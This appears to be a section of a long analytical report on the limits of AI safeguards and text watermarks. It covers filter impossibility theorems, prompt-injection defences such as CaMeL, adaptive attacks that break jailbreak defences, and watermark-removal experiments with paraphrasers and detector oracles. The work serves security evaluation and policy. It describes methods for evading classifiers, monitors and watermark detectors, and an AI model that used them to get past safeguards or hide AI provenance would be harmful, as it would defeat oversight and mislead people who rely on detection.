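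The theorem on prompt filters also does not rule out a second check on the model's output. The altered model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter can still catch the answer if the harm is recognisable. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model uses. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is a guarantee for every possible model, but a small filter may still work well on a particular one.

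### Advice that helps both sides

Even a perfect test of harm would not identify the user making a request. Mattsson and colleagues study this problem using zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are a defender and an attacker, and an AI with unlimited computing power publishes advice that both can read.

Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors while a burglar tries one. The owner loses £3,000 if the burglar tries the front door while it is unguarded, and £1,000 if he tries the back door while it is unguarded. The guard's best strategy is to watch the front door at random 75% of the time, which limits the expected loss to £750 whichever door the burglar tries. The burglar's best strategy is to try the front door with a probability q that makes the expected loss the same whichever door the guard watches, so 3q = 1 − q and q is 25%.

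In a large game, the difficult part is finding out which of the many options belong in the mix. The defender's best strategy reveals this, and the attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold if the attacker can solve such equations and anything else the defender can solve:

- The advice lets the defender work out the best strategy in every game.
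- In at least one game, the attacker can't work out theirs.
- Both players receive the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

The theorem covers almost all zero-sum games, leaving out only certain degenerate ones. It relies on a modest difference in difficulty, because an ordinary computer can solve all these games in polynomial time. They are "hard" only in the sense that extra processors are not believed to speed up the work much. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a version based on a harder problem, in which the defender must divide resources of different strengths between two targets.

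The first condition is very demanding, and the theorem leaves open how much harm an AI could avoid by being slightly less helpful. Another model in the paper, in which the AI knows facts that the players don't, partly answers this. In one game, the world has four equally likely states. If both players know the state, the defender wins in two and the attacker wins in the other two. Without advice, or if the AI always announces the state, each player wins half of the time. If the AI announces only the two states that favour the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time. The AI can therefore help the defender more by choosing carefully what to reveal than by staying silent or revealing everything.

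When the game isn't zero-sum, an AI that tries to help the defender can leave the defender worse off just by existing. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong. An attacker who sees no proof then concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. A binding promise that the AI would stay silent would prevent this.

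A provider can avoid the impossibility theorem by giving up the third condition. It could vet its users, or encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it. It could also have the model present questions that are easier for a real victim to answer than for a bully, but an attacker can prepare convincing answers.

### A watermark, a defence or an attack on every classifier

Many safeguards use classifiers to sort inputs into permitted and forbidden. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask which classification tasks anyone can defend. They consider yes-or-no questions with a correct answer for every input, and measure effort by the size of the circuit needed to do the work. Their theorem says that at least one of three things exists for each task:

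- A watermark. This is a mark on the classifier itself rather than on its output. The owner has secret test questions that look like ordinary data. Someone who copied the classifier will get them wrong, while someone who trained their own can get them right.
- An adversarial defence. The defender's classifier either answers nearly all the attacker's questions correctly or recognises that they didn't come from the normal source of data.
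- A transferable attack. The attacker's questions look like ordinary data but cause too many errors in every classifier that a defender with the same resources could build.

The proof models the contest between a watermark's owner and someone trying to remove it as a zero-sum game. A successful strategy for removing watermarks can be turned into a defence. If no such strategy exists, there is either a watermark or a transferable attack.

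If learning the task takes effort S, the watermark and the defence hold only against opponents whose effort is below about √S, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For example, a defender who uses a trillion units of effort is protected against attackers who use well under a million. Głuch and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a defender should use about T² effort to resist an attacker who uses effort T. If a defence with that much effort fails, the task may have a transferable attack.

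The project's web page, *Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks*, says that the theorem holds for "almost every learning task", although the paper's main text says every task. A footnote in the paper adds that the result holds only at some large input sizes, which occur with a certain frequency.

Głuch and colleagues show that transferable attacks exist by constructing a task in which half of the data is encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the boundary between the two answers lies and sends encrypted points close to it. The defender can't tell these from other encrypted points and can't locate the boundary precisely enough to label them. For a target error rate of 1%, and ignoring constant factors, an attacker with 100 units of effort can fool defenders with up to 10,000 units. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a pair of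 distributions that are very different but computationally indistinguishable, so simple tasks are unlikely to have such attacks.

Some tasks have a defence against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, provided the correct rule comes from a class with a limited VC-dimension. The VC-dimension is the largest number of points that rules from the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines through the centre of a circle, for example, have a VC-dimension of 2. The guarantee doesn't cover chatbots, because they generate text instead of choosing between two labels. It also assumes that the defender can recognise data from an unusual source and refuse to answer, which would inconvenience honest users with unusual questions.

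### Certified classifiers for small changes

A certified defence guarantees that a classifier's answer won't change if an attacker alters the input by less than a stated distance. Głuch and colleagues mention one such defence, randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

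For two possible labels, the guaranteed distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations under the normal distribution. If σ = 0.5, the distance is about 1.16 when p = 0.99 and about 0.64 when p = 0.9. A program can only estimate p by sampling, so it issues the certificate at a chosen confidence level.

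These distances are small. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.73. That is outside the first guarantee, even if the picture looks the same. An attacker who changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image can change each by only about 0.003 before reaching the limit. The certificate therefore does not cover most crops, rotations and stickers. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a harmful image that the classifier wrongly accepts may have a valid certificate.

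For text, a certificate that allowed two changed words would have the same weakness against paraphrasing as the watermark theorems that count edits.

### Judging a program or watching its actions

Agents that write and run programs allow a different kind of guarantee, because a safeguard can control a program's actions as well as its text. Judging a program in advance can be impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Safeguards that test the program by running it for up to a million steps all permit it.

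*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of text, a computable exact guard exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a string breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do damage when run does not. Under a policy that fails it, every computable guard makes infinitely many mistakes.

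The theorem doesn't establish how often those mistakes occur in practice, and it doesn't apply if the model's outputs have a maximum length, because a guard could then in principle look up each output in an enormous table. When Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, the problem cases were adversarial rather than typical, but an attacker can choose to write one of them. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole limit to check some programs.

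Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list of approved programs and refuse all others. The list must include every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse, which is possible only if the programs it must allow are chosen so that such a list exists.

A monitor's task is easier than a guard's because it observes each action just before it happens and can stop the program. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists whenever an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. A monitor can therefore perfectly enforce a rule against sending messages outside a company. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the monitor can't observe or harm done through permitted actions, such as sending a colleague an insulting message.

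### Agents that confine untrusted data

An agent may read emails or web pages that contain instructions from an attacker, an attack called prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this by separating the agent's plan from the data it handles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts:

1. A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a program.
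2. A quarantined language model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, but it can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that a plumber has emailed. The plan is to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the instruction has no effect, because the plan was complete before any model read the email and the model that reads it can't send anything. This protection comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

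The attacker can still supply false data. If the email gives the attacker's account number, the plan will use that number unless the policy forbids it, for example by allowing payments only to saved accounts. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the policy is. It also doesn't cover what the quarantined model writes, so an email containing false claims can still lead to a misleading summary.

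The interpreter is another possible weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans use a language similar to Python, whose handling of errors and data types makes it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for security instead.

Other designs have different gaps. FIDES labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and blocks any tool call that breaks the rules for those labels. Villa and colleagues note that people have to write these rules by hand, and that the system's completeness is unknown, meaning it is unclear how often it stops without finishing its task. Conseca has a language model write a new policy for each task and then checks the agent's actions one at a time. An attacker who controls the planning model can look for a series of actions that each pass the check but together do harm, much like a mosaic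 prompt.

CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the user is honest. If the user is the attacker, the privileged model treats the harmful request as a trusted instruction and writes a plan to carry it out. Only a refusal by the model or a policy that forbids the actions themselves would stop that plan.

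## Experiments that measure attackers of stated strength

Unlike a proof, an experiment covers only the attackers that researchers built, but it can measure things that proofs don't establish, such as how long a random walk takes on a real essay or what a good paraphraser costs to train. Published removal rates for text watermarks range from about 10% to nearly 100%, mostly because studies differ in the attacker, the watermark and the definition of success.

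### The random walk on news articles

Zhang and colleagues tested their own random-walk attack on three text watermarks. The watermarked model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, continued news articles for about 200 tokens. The attacker knew neither the key nor the scheme. A weaker language model proposed new wording for short spans of text, and a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, accepted or rejected each change. GPT-3.5 or a grammar tool caught errors that the reward model missed.

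| Watermark | Mean z before | Mean z after | GPT-4 quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists that depend on preceding tokens (KGW) | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| One fixed green list (Unigram) | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
| Long secret sequence (EXP) | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

The researchers chose enough steps to bring the average z below 1.645, the threshold for 5% false positives. If the KGW scores were spread symmetrically around their average of 1.6, a detector with that threshold would still flag nearly half of the attacked texts. A detector with the recommended threshold of 4 would flag far fewer.

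GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, judged quality by comparing each attacked text with the original. It compared each pair in both orders because it tends to favour whichever text comes first. A strong preference for the attacked text scored +1, a strong preference for the original scored −1, and everything else scored 0. A result of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the attacked text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. Because slight preferences scored 0, an attack that made every text slightly worse would also score 0.

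As a check, Zhang and colleagues had the weaker model write 40 of the articles by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. The attack is interesting because the weaker model, which the attacker used for editing, could not have produced comparable text alone.

Longer texts did not help the detector much against the attack. The z-score of untouched text kept rising with length, as the formula predicts, but the z-score of attacked text levelled off.

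The method also worked on two image watermarks after 100 accepted edits. The average p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked image would score at least as high, rose from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one watermark and 0.21 for the other. The editing model was only slightly weaker than the marked ones, so Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Tracing edited texts to their origin

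*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested two assumptions behind the random-walk theorem: that the walk soon becomes independent of its starting point, and that an automatic judge can prevent quality from falling along the way.

To test the first, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the edited text had come from. They used seven editing tools, ranging from one that replaced single words (1,000 steps) to one that paraphrased the whole document (100 steps). If the walk had come within 0.01 of its stationary distribution, no classifier could have exceeded 51% accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B identified the origin in all but 53 of the 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the other 53.

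These walks were therefore far from mixed. The theorem still holds, because it applies only after a walk has mixed, and its bound allows mixing to take thousands of accepted steps or far more. But the tests weaken the practical claim that attackers can reach that point with ordinary tools and budgets.

However, removing a particular watermark doesn't require full mixing. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence editing removed one watermark from 75% of texts, even though the tracing tests with that tool never failed.

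### How often removal preserved quality

To test the second assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 edited texts that people had compared with the originals, and measured how well automatic judges agreed with those people. The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Llama 3.1, which also generated the watermarked text, scored 67%, which weakens the argument that the watermarked model could serve as its own quality oracle.

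The best judge was too expensive for attacks with hundreds of steps, so the attacks used a cheaper reward model with an F1 of 70%. A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack has many steps. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad edits and its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of approving at least one of 50 bad edits.

The attacks targeted three watermarks on text from Llama 3.1: the KGW green list; SIR, which chooses its green list from the meaning of the preceding text; and Adaptive, which marks only tokens chosen from many plausible options. On average, the attacks removed the mark 26% of the time. Ten volunteers then compared 289 of the successfully attacked texts with the originals, without knowing which was which, and judged 117 (40%) at least as good. Adjusting each attack's removal rate for the share of its texts judged at least as good lowers the average to about 10%.

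These averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and editing tool, but an attacker would not choose a tool at random. The table lists the averages separately from the best result for each watermark.

| Watermark | Removed, average of seven tools | Removed, best tool | Removed with quality preserved, average | Removed with quality preserved, best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 24% | 57% | 10% | 23% |
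| SIR | 44% | 75% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 45% | 4% | 18% |

An attacker who used the best tool each time would succeed about 30% of the time after human review, three times the headline figure. This estimate is somewhat high, because the best tools were chosen after the results were known and each tool's result is based on a review of at most 20 texts.

The human test may also be slightly too strict. Volunteers could call a tie, but people comparing two equally good texts will sometimes prefer one anyway, and the attack counted as a failure whenever they preferred the original.

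Access to a detector would also have helped the attacker, because the detection score fell and rose during each walk. An attacker who could see the score and stop at its lowest point would have removed the mark 36% of the time instead of 26%. Both rates are from before any human review.

### An attacker who knows the algorithm

In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (ICML 2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) modelled an attacker who knows the watermarking algorithm but not the key, has never seen the provider's marked text, and can't query the detector. The attacker can still practise by running the same algorithm with other keys on a small open model and training a paraphraser to defeat it.

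Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. The trained paraphrasers evaded each of the four tested watermarks at least 96% of the time, including a green list and the undetectable scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. The paraphrasers had at most 7 billion parameters, while one of the watermarked models had 70 billion.

On one of the watermarks, simple edits such as swapping words or inserting contractions evaded detection less than 20% of the time, and GPT-3.5 evaded it 86% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model evaded it 62% of the time without the training, and models of that size did so 91% to 98% of the time with it.

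Attackers gained little from knowing the exact algorithm. Paraphrasers trained against one watermark evaded the others at least 94% of the time. Diaa and colleagues suggest that this is because all four schemes hide their signal in individual tokens. A provider would therefore gain little protection from keeping its algorithm secret if the algorithm resembled the published ones.

In one example, a marked passage about *Don Quixote* contained 163 green tokens and 36 red ones. The untrained model's paraphrase had 125 green and 69 red, and the trained model's had 81 green and 78 red. If the green and red lists were the same size, the z-scores would be about 9.0, 4.0 and 0.2. The untrained model's paraphrase would be at the recommended threshold, and the trained model's would look like unmarked text.

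### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested a green-list watermark and used models with 70 billion parameters to generate some of the text. Their attackers and measurements were quite different.

| | Harel-Canada and colleagues | Diaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the algorithm | None | Trains against it with other keys |
| Editing | Many edits, each needing a judge's approval | One paraphrase of the whole text |
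| Mark counts as removed if | The score is typical of unmarked text (within two standard deviations of the average) | The detector misses it at 1% false positives |
| Final judge of quality | People comparing it with the original | Language models |

The first two rows probably matter most. The random walk makes changes that a judge approves, without targeting the detection score, and the watermark weakens as a side effect. The trained paraphraser learned which rewordings defeat detection.

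Text quality explains some of the remaining difference. Diaa and colleagues measured quality with several automatic metrics, and acknowledge that a language model's judgement is noisy and may not match a person's. If people had rejected 60% of the successful paraphrases, as they did in the other study, a 97% success rate would have fallen to about 39%, still well above 10%. A paraphrase made in one pass may well read better than a text patched together from hundreds of edits, but we can't tell from these two papers because the same readers did not judge the texts from both.

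An attack's success also depends on the watermark. Carmona and colleagues ran a paraphraser from Diaa and colleagues, which had been trained against Unigram, on a wider set of schemes and measured how much of the detector's advantage over guessing remained. On text from a small open model, 7% of the advantage remained for a green list that depends on several preceding tokens, and 34% for SynthID-Text. More remained for the two schemes with more stable keys, 77% for SIR and 85% for Unigram.

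The 85% for Unigram and the near-total evasion in the original study measure different things, so they need not conflict. Carmona and colleagues used AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds, while a provider has to pick one with few false alarms. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and 85% of the advantage survives, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches only about 39% of marked texts. The attack then evades detection most of the time even though most of the advantage remains. If 34% survives, the detector catches about 4%.

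Two 2026 studies of SynthID-Text differ even more. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had originally found it. In *Vaporizer*, the best paraphraser succeeded on only 14% of texts. The first study started with weak marks, since its detector found only about 20% of them before the attack. *Vaporizer* counted an attack as successful only if the text's score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 under this scheme, so even an attack that erased the mark completely would succeed only about half the time.

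Stated false-positive rates can mislead in the same way. *VOW* (2026) compared detectors on a million unmarked texts, with thresholds that should have produced 10 false alarms each. One version of the green list produced 10 and another produced 136. The second detector flags text more readily than its stated rate implies, so it is harder to evade, and an attack tested against it looks weaker than it is.

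### Ordinary edits and newer tools

Some tests limit the attacker to a fixed number of changes, as the proofs do. *Look It Up* (2026) allows changes to 10% of the tokens, on the grounds that someone able to rewrite the whole text could usually generate an unmarked one instead. The paper's watermark carries a hidden message, and its match rate was still nearly 60% in one of these tests. This result measures robustness to light editing and is only weak evidence of robustness to paraphrasing.

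Even light editing can greatly weaken a watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the test results OpenAI published in October 2026 for its own text watermark. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%. *EntroBench* (2026) likewise found that common user behaviour can substantially weaken watermarks even when nobody is trying to remove them.

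The random-walk tests used tools that were already modest in 2025. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the sentences, an older model filled in short spans, and the document paraphraser took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues noted that cheaper reasoning models might make better judges. An attacker in late 2026 has access to stronger models for both rewriting and judging, so the 26% and 10% figures are best read as results for tools of that earlier generation.

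A more accurate judge would reject more bad edits, which should narrow the gap between how often an attack removes the watermark and how often it does so while preserving quality. It would not by itself speed up mixing, because it can't create a path of good texts between two very different essays. A stronger editing model might speed up mixing by making larger changes in a single step.

Diaa and colleagues found that in direct paraphrasing attacks, larger paraphrasers produced better text than smaller ones at similar evasion rates. *VOW* tested several watermarks against newer paraphrasing tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and none remained reliably detectable. The paper's own watermark was detected in 99% of unaltered 200-token texts, but the paper limits its intended use to largely unedited content.

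### Post-hoc detectors

A post-hoc detector has no secret key, and the features it relies on may be widely known. Anthropic mentions that such software can pick up AI prose's frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences that deny one thing to assert another. A writer who knows about these habits can edit them out or ask a model to.

The attacker in many tests has only a paraphraser. Carmona and colleagues, citing experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, write that classifiers trained to separate human from machine text fail under simple paraphrasing. DIPPER, one of the standard paraphrasers in watermark research, was built to evade such detectors. Watermarks that depend little on exact wording held up much better against DIPPER. Unigram kept 92% of its advantage over guessing, while KGW with a longer context kept 21%.

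Detectors can also fail without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found several detectors biased against people writing in English as a second language, and a survey from the same year that concluded existing evaluations did not reflect realistic conditions. A detector's benchmark score therefore applies only to the writers, models and editing tools in the test. A score from 2023 gives little indication of how well a detector would identify text from a 2026 chatbot told to imitate a particular student, because both the writing and the attacker have changed.

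A stronger test would let the attacker query the detector and revise the text in response, as in the security games for watermarks. This attacker is realistic because many commercial detectors let anyone paste in a text and see the result. A test that paraphrases each text once with a fixed tool measures only how well the detector works against people who never check whether they have evaded it.

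### Safeguards and attackers who adapt

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. Developers often run a fixed collection of known attacks against a new defence and report how many succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

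Two of the defences add text to the prompt to remind the model what its user asked for. Known attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated attack that adjusted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence uses an optimised prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests, and two adaptive methods got past it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked on the same models with and without these prompts.

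An online competition also drew more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of the two reminder defences and 178 on the other. People succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the fixed attacks had never worked. Automated search is still a poor substitute for human attackers. One widely used method needs about 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens, and it often fails anyway. A developer who reports that this method failed has tested the defence against an attacker that makes many queries but is not very capable.

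Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some attacks, access to the model's internals or its output probabilities. They also tested each defence by itself, and a company that combines several defences, limits queries and closes suspicious accounts might stop many of the same attackers. The high success rates in the study can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences came with different benchmarks.

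The study shows that a result on a fixed test does not justify a general claim. The 1% success rate was accurate, but only for the attacks in the benchmark, which were written before the defence existed.

### Timed red-teaming and bounties

In red-teaming, a developer invites people to attack a system and report what they find. If the developer also records the hours they spend, the developer can estimate how much effort a break takes. Suppose 100 testers spend 20 hours each on a safeguard and nobody gets through. If successes arrive at random at a constant rate, the developer can be 95% confident that a break takes an average of at least about 670 hours of similar work (the 2,000 total hours divided by three).

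That bound may be reassuring for a system with a few hundred users, but it would allow up to 1,500 breaks of a public chatbot that attracts a million hours of hostile effort. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Attackers learn from failed attempts and from each other, and people who could never have found a successful prompt can copy it in seconds, so the second break may take a minute even if the first took 670 hours.

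The result also depends on who the testers were and what they had to achieve. Testers who had to get full answers to ten forbidden questions with one prompt faced a harder task than an attacker who needs a single answer. A test that bans certain tools, or ends before a new model comes out, doesn't measure attackers who have those tools or that model. The six fields of a security claim apply to these tests as well as to watermarks.

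A bounty measures the cost of an attack in money. If someone claims a $20,000 reward, the developer learns that at least one person could break the system and was willing to do so for that amount. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. The attack may cost more than $20,000, or few capable people may have heard about the offer. Someone may also have found a break and kept it secret because using or selling it was worth more than the reward. A bounty is most informative when the developer publishes how many people tried and for how long.

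A single successful attack therefore proves that a system is insecure against anyone with the same access and resources. A failed attack gives only a rough minimum for the resources those attackers would need with the methods they tried, and that minimum may not hold for other methods. In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, replacing single words never removed the Adaptive watermark, even with 1,000 steps per text, but paraphrasing the whole document removed it 45% of the time.

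## What deployed systems and EU rules promise, and against whom

Most people learn how robust a watermark is from a company's announcement or from the rules the company must follow. These are also security claims, but they rarely describe the attacker. This omission now has legal consequences in the European Union, where a law that took effect in August 2026 requires AI companies to make their marks robust.

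### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form that others can detect. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

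The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how authorities should read "reliability" and "robustness". Reliability concerns unaltered content. Robustness means identifying content correctly under varying conditions, including "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". The legal duty therefore covers deliberate attacks, but the definition does not specify the attacker's knowledge or effort.

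The duty also covers only what is technically feasible. Providers do not have to use methods that nobody has developed yet, and the state of the art need not include the latest experimental research. This limit matters because Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker who may rewrite freely can remove any watermark. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) conclude in *Watermarking* that the practical question is which evidence survives which changes, at what error rates and under which documented conditions.

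The usual way to show compliance is to sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance. But a provider that does not sign has to justify its own methods and, as Delbianco and colleagues note, may face more questions from regulators. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

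The Code requires images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs to carry both digitally signed metadata, which is hard to forge but easy to strip, and an imperceptible watermark, which should remain if the metadata is removed. Plain text in a chat window or on a website cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, because the drafters judged that current methods are not even minimally reliable below that length. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code altogether.

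Plain text therefore has the least protection, because the watermark is its only mark. An attacker who removes the watermark from a photograph must still deal with the metadata. Signatories may also keep a searchable log of their outputs, but under the Code a log cannot replace marking.

### Which attacks a provider has to test

Measure 3.3 of the Code covers robustness and treats ordinary processing separately from malicious attacks. Signatories commit to making their marks robust to ordinary processing. For text, this includes swapping words, substituting lookalike letters from other alphabets, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. For pictures, it includes compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning.

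The Code acknowledges that the damage depends on the settings, but it does not specify any. One provider could replace 2% of the words and another 40%, and both could report that they had tested "lexical substitution".

Paraphrasing is a surprising item on a list of ordinary operations because it defeats many text watermarks. *VOW* reports that the detection rate of its own watermark fell below 10% under both paraphrasing tools in its main test, at every setting. The Code's commitment to robustness applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider of plain text can probably comply with a watermark that paraphrasing erases, as long as no mature method does better. Without that qualification, the provider might have no way to comply.

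The commitment on malicious behaviour is weaker. Signatories promise to assess how well their marks resist attacks such as copying, removal, regeneration and modification. They choose which attacks to consider, based on what is plausible for the content and its use. A provider could assess its marks against the student with a thesaurus from the first section's table, or against the rewriting program that can query a detector.

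Leaving the choice of attackers open is reasonable because a forged news photograph attracts different attackers from a product description, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The Code encourages signatories to update their threat assessments often, and the European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

Results from different companies cannot be compared. Two providers may both report 95% detection under attack, even though one tested against an attacker who swapped a few words and the other against an attacker who trained a paraphraser. Recognised benchmarks would help, but until the EU's AI Office endorses some, signatories to the Code use internal benchmarks and industry practice. They may invite outside experts to attack their systems, but they don't have to. Regulators can request the compliance documents, but the Code does not require companies to publish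 them.

Measure 3.3 also has a technical problem. Under it, signatories measure resistance to malice by whether their tools can detect that someone has tampered with a mark or changed it to misrepresent where the content came from. Signed metadata makes this detection possible for a file, but a robust text watermark does not, which is why piggyback spoofing works. Detecting tampering in plain text would require the additional fragile mark that Pang suggested, which the Code does not call for.

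The guidelines have different rules for paraphrasing and translation, two common ways to remove a watermark. If a chatbot paraphrases a text enough to change the text's style, structure and meaning, it has to mark the result. Someone who uses a compliant commercial chatbot to remove Claude's watermark may therefore end up with another company's watermark. But the guidelines count AI translation as standard editing, which is exempt, so using a translation program to translate a text into another language and back may leave no mark. Someone running an open model on their own computer can also switch off any watermark it has.

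### Free detectors and unlimited queries

Signatories must provide a free detector for each kind of mark. They can publish a specification, distribute software or run an online service. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and civil society groups always get unlimited free access.

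An attacker can use a detector as an oracle. The Code encourages rate limits, but an attacker could exploit the exemption for trusted groups. Daily limits would make Lee and Chang's query attack on an image watermark impractical, but the attack would be much easier through an account without a limit. To get one, an attacker would need to pose as a researcher or steal the login of someone at a university.

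Privacy rules make such an attack harder to spot. Its clearest sign would be thousands of slightly different copies of the same picture, but the Code requires a provider to delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished. The provider may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security, so it can count an account's requests but cannot keep the submissions to compare them with later ones. The deletion rule protects people who check confidential documents, but it also protects attackers who test many versions of the same document.

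Under the guidelines, detectors should ideally run on the user's own device. This is safe for signed metadata because anyone can verify it with a public key. For a watermark with a secret key, it would put the key inside software that attackers can take apart. They could then test edits without limit and probably forge marks. The Code calls for security measures where uncontrolled access could weaken a watermark, so a provider can justify keeping such a detector as an online service.

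The Code makes an exception for plain text, letting signatories restrict detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard. It justifies the restriction by text detectors' lower reliability and the risk of misleading results, but the restriction also keeps most attackers from using the detectors as oracles.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a public "signpost", a mark that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector, so that users don't have to try a hundred of them. An attacker could also use it to learn which company's watermark to remove, so under the Code, a signpost must not weaken the other marks.

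### How SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method behind Claude's watermark, chooses words by holding a tournament. In the simplest version, which has one round, each token is produced as follows:

1. The model draws two candidate tokens from its usual probabilities.
2. A secret function gives each candidate a bit, 0 or 1, which depends on the key and the preceding tokens.
3. The candidate with the higher bit wins. A coin toss settles ties.

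If the two candidates are different, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so it has a 1 three quarters of the time. If both draws gave the same token, its bit is 1 half the time. Write C for the probability that the two draws match. The chance that the chosen token has a 1 is then

1/2 + (1 − C)/4.

The chance is 62.5% when two words are equally likely (C = ½) and 50%, the same as in unmarked text, when only one word fits (C = 1). The detector recomputes the bits and checks for more ones than chance would produce. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, a detector with 1% false positives would need about 250 tokens to catch 95% of marked texts. The deployed method uses several rounds to get more evidence from each token, but Delbianco and colleagues warn that the first round's signal cannot simply be multiplied by the number of rounds.

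The signal is small in practice. In *Vaporizer*'s tests, marked text scored 0.563 on average and unmarked text scored 0.501.

In the largest published test of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind used user ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses to compare the quality of marked and unmarked text, and found no significant difference. This supports the claim that readers don't notice the watermark, but it does not show that the watermark is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that anyone who can send prompts to a model can run. On an open model marked with SynthID-Text, the test detected the watermark with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. It found no watermark in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash API, consistent with Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark only in the Gemini website and app.

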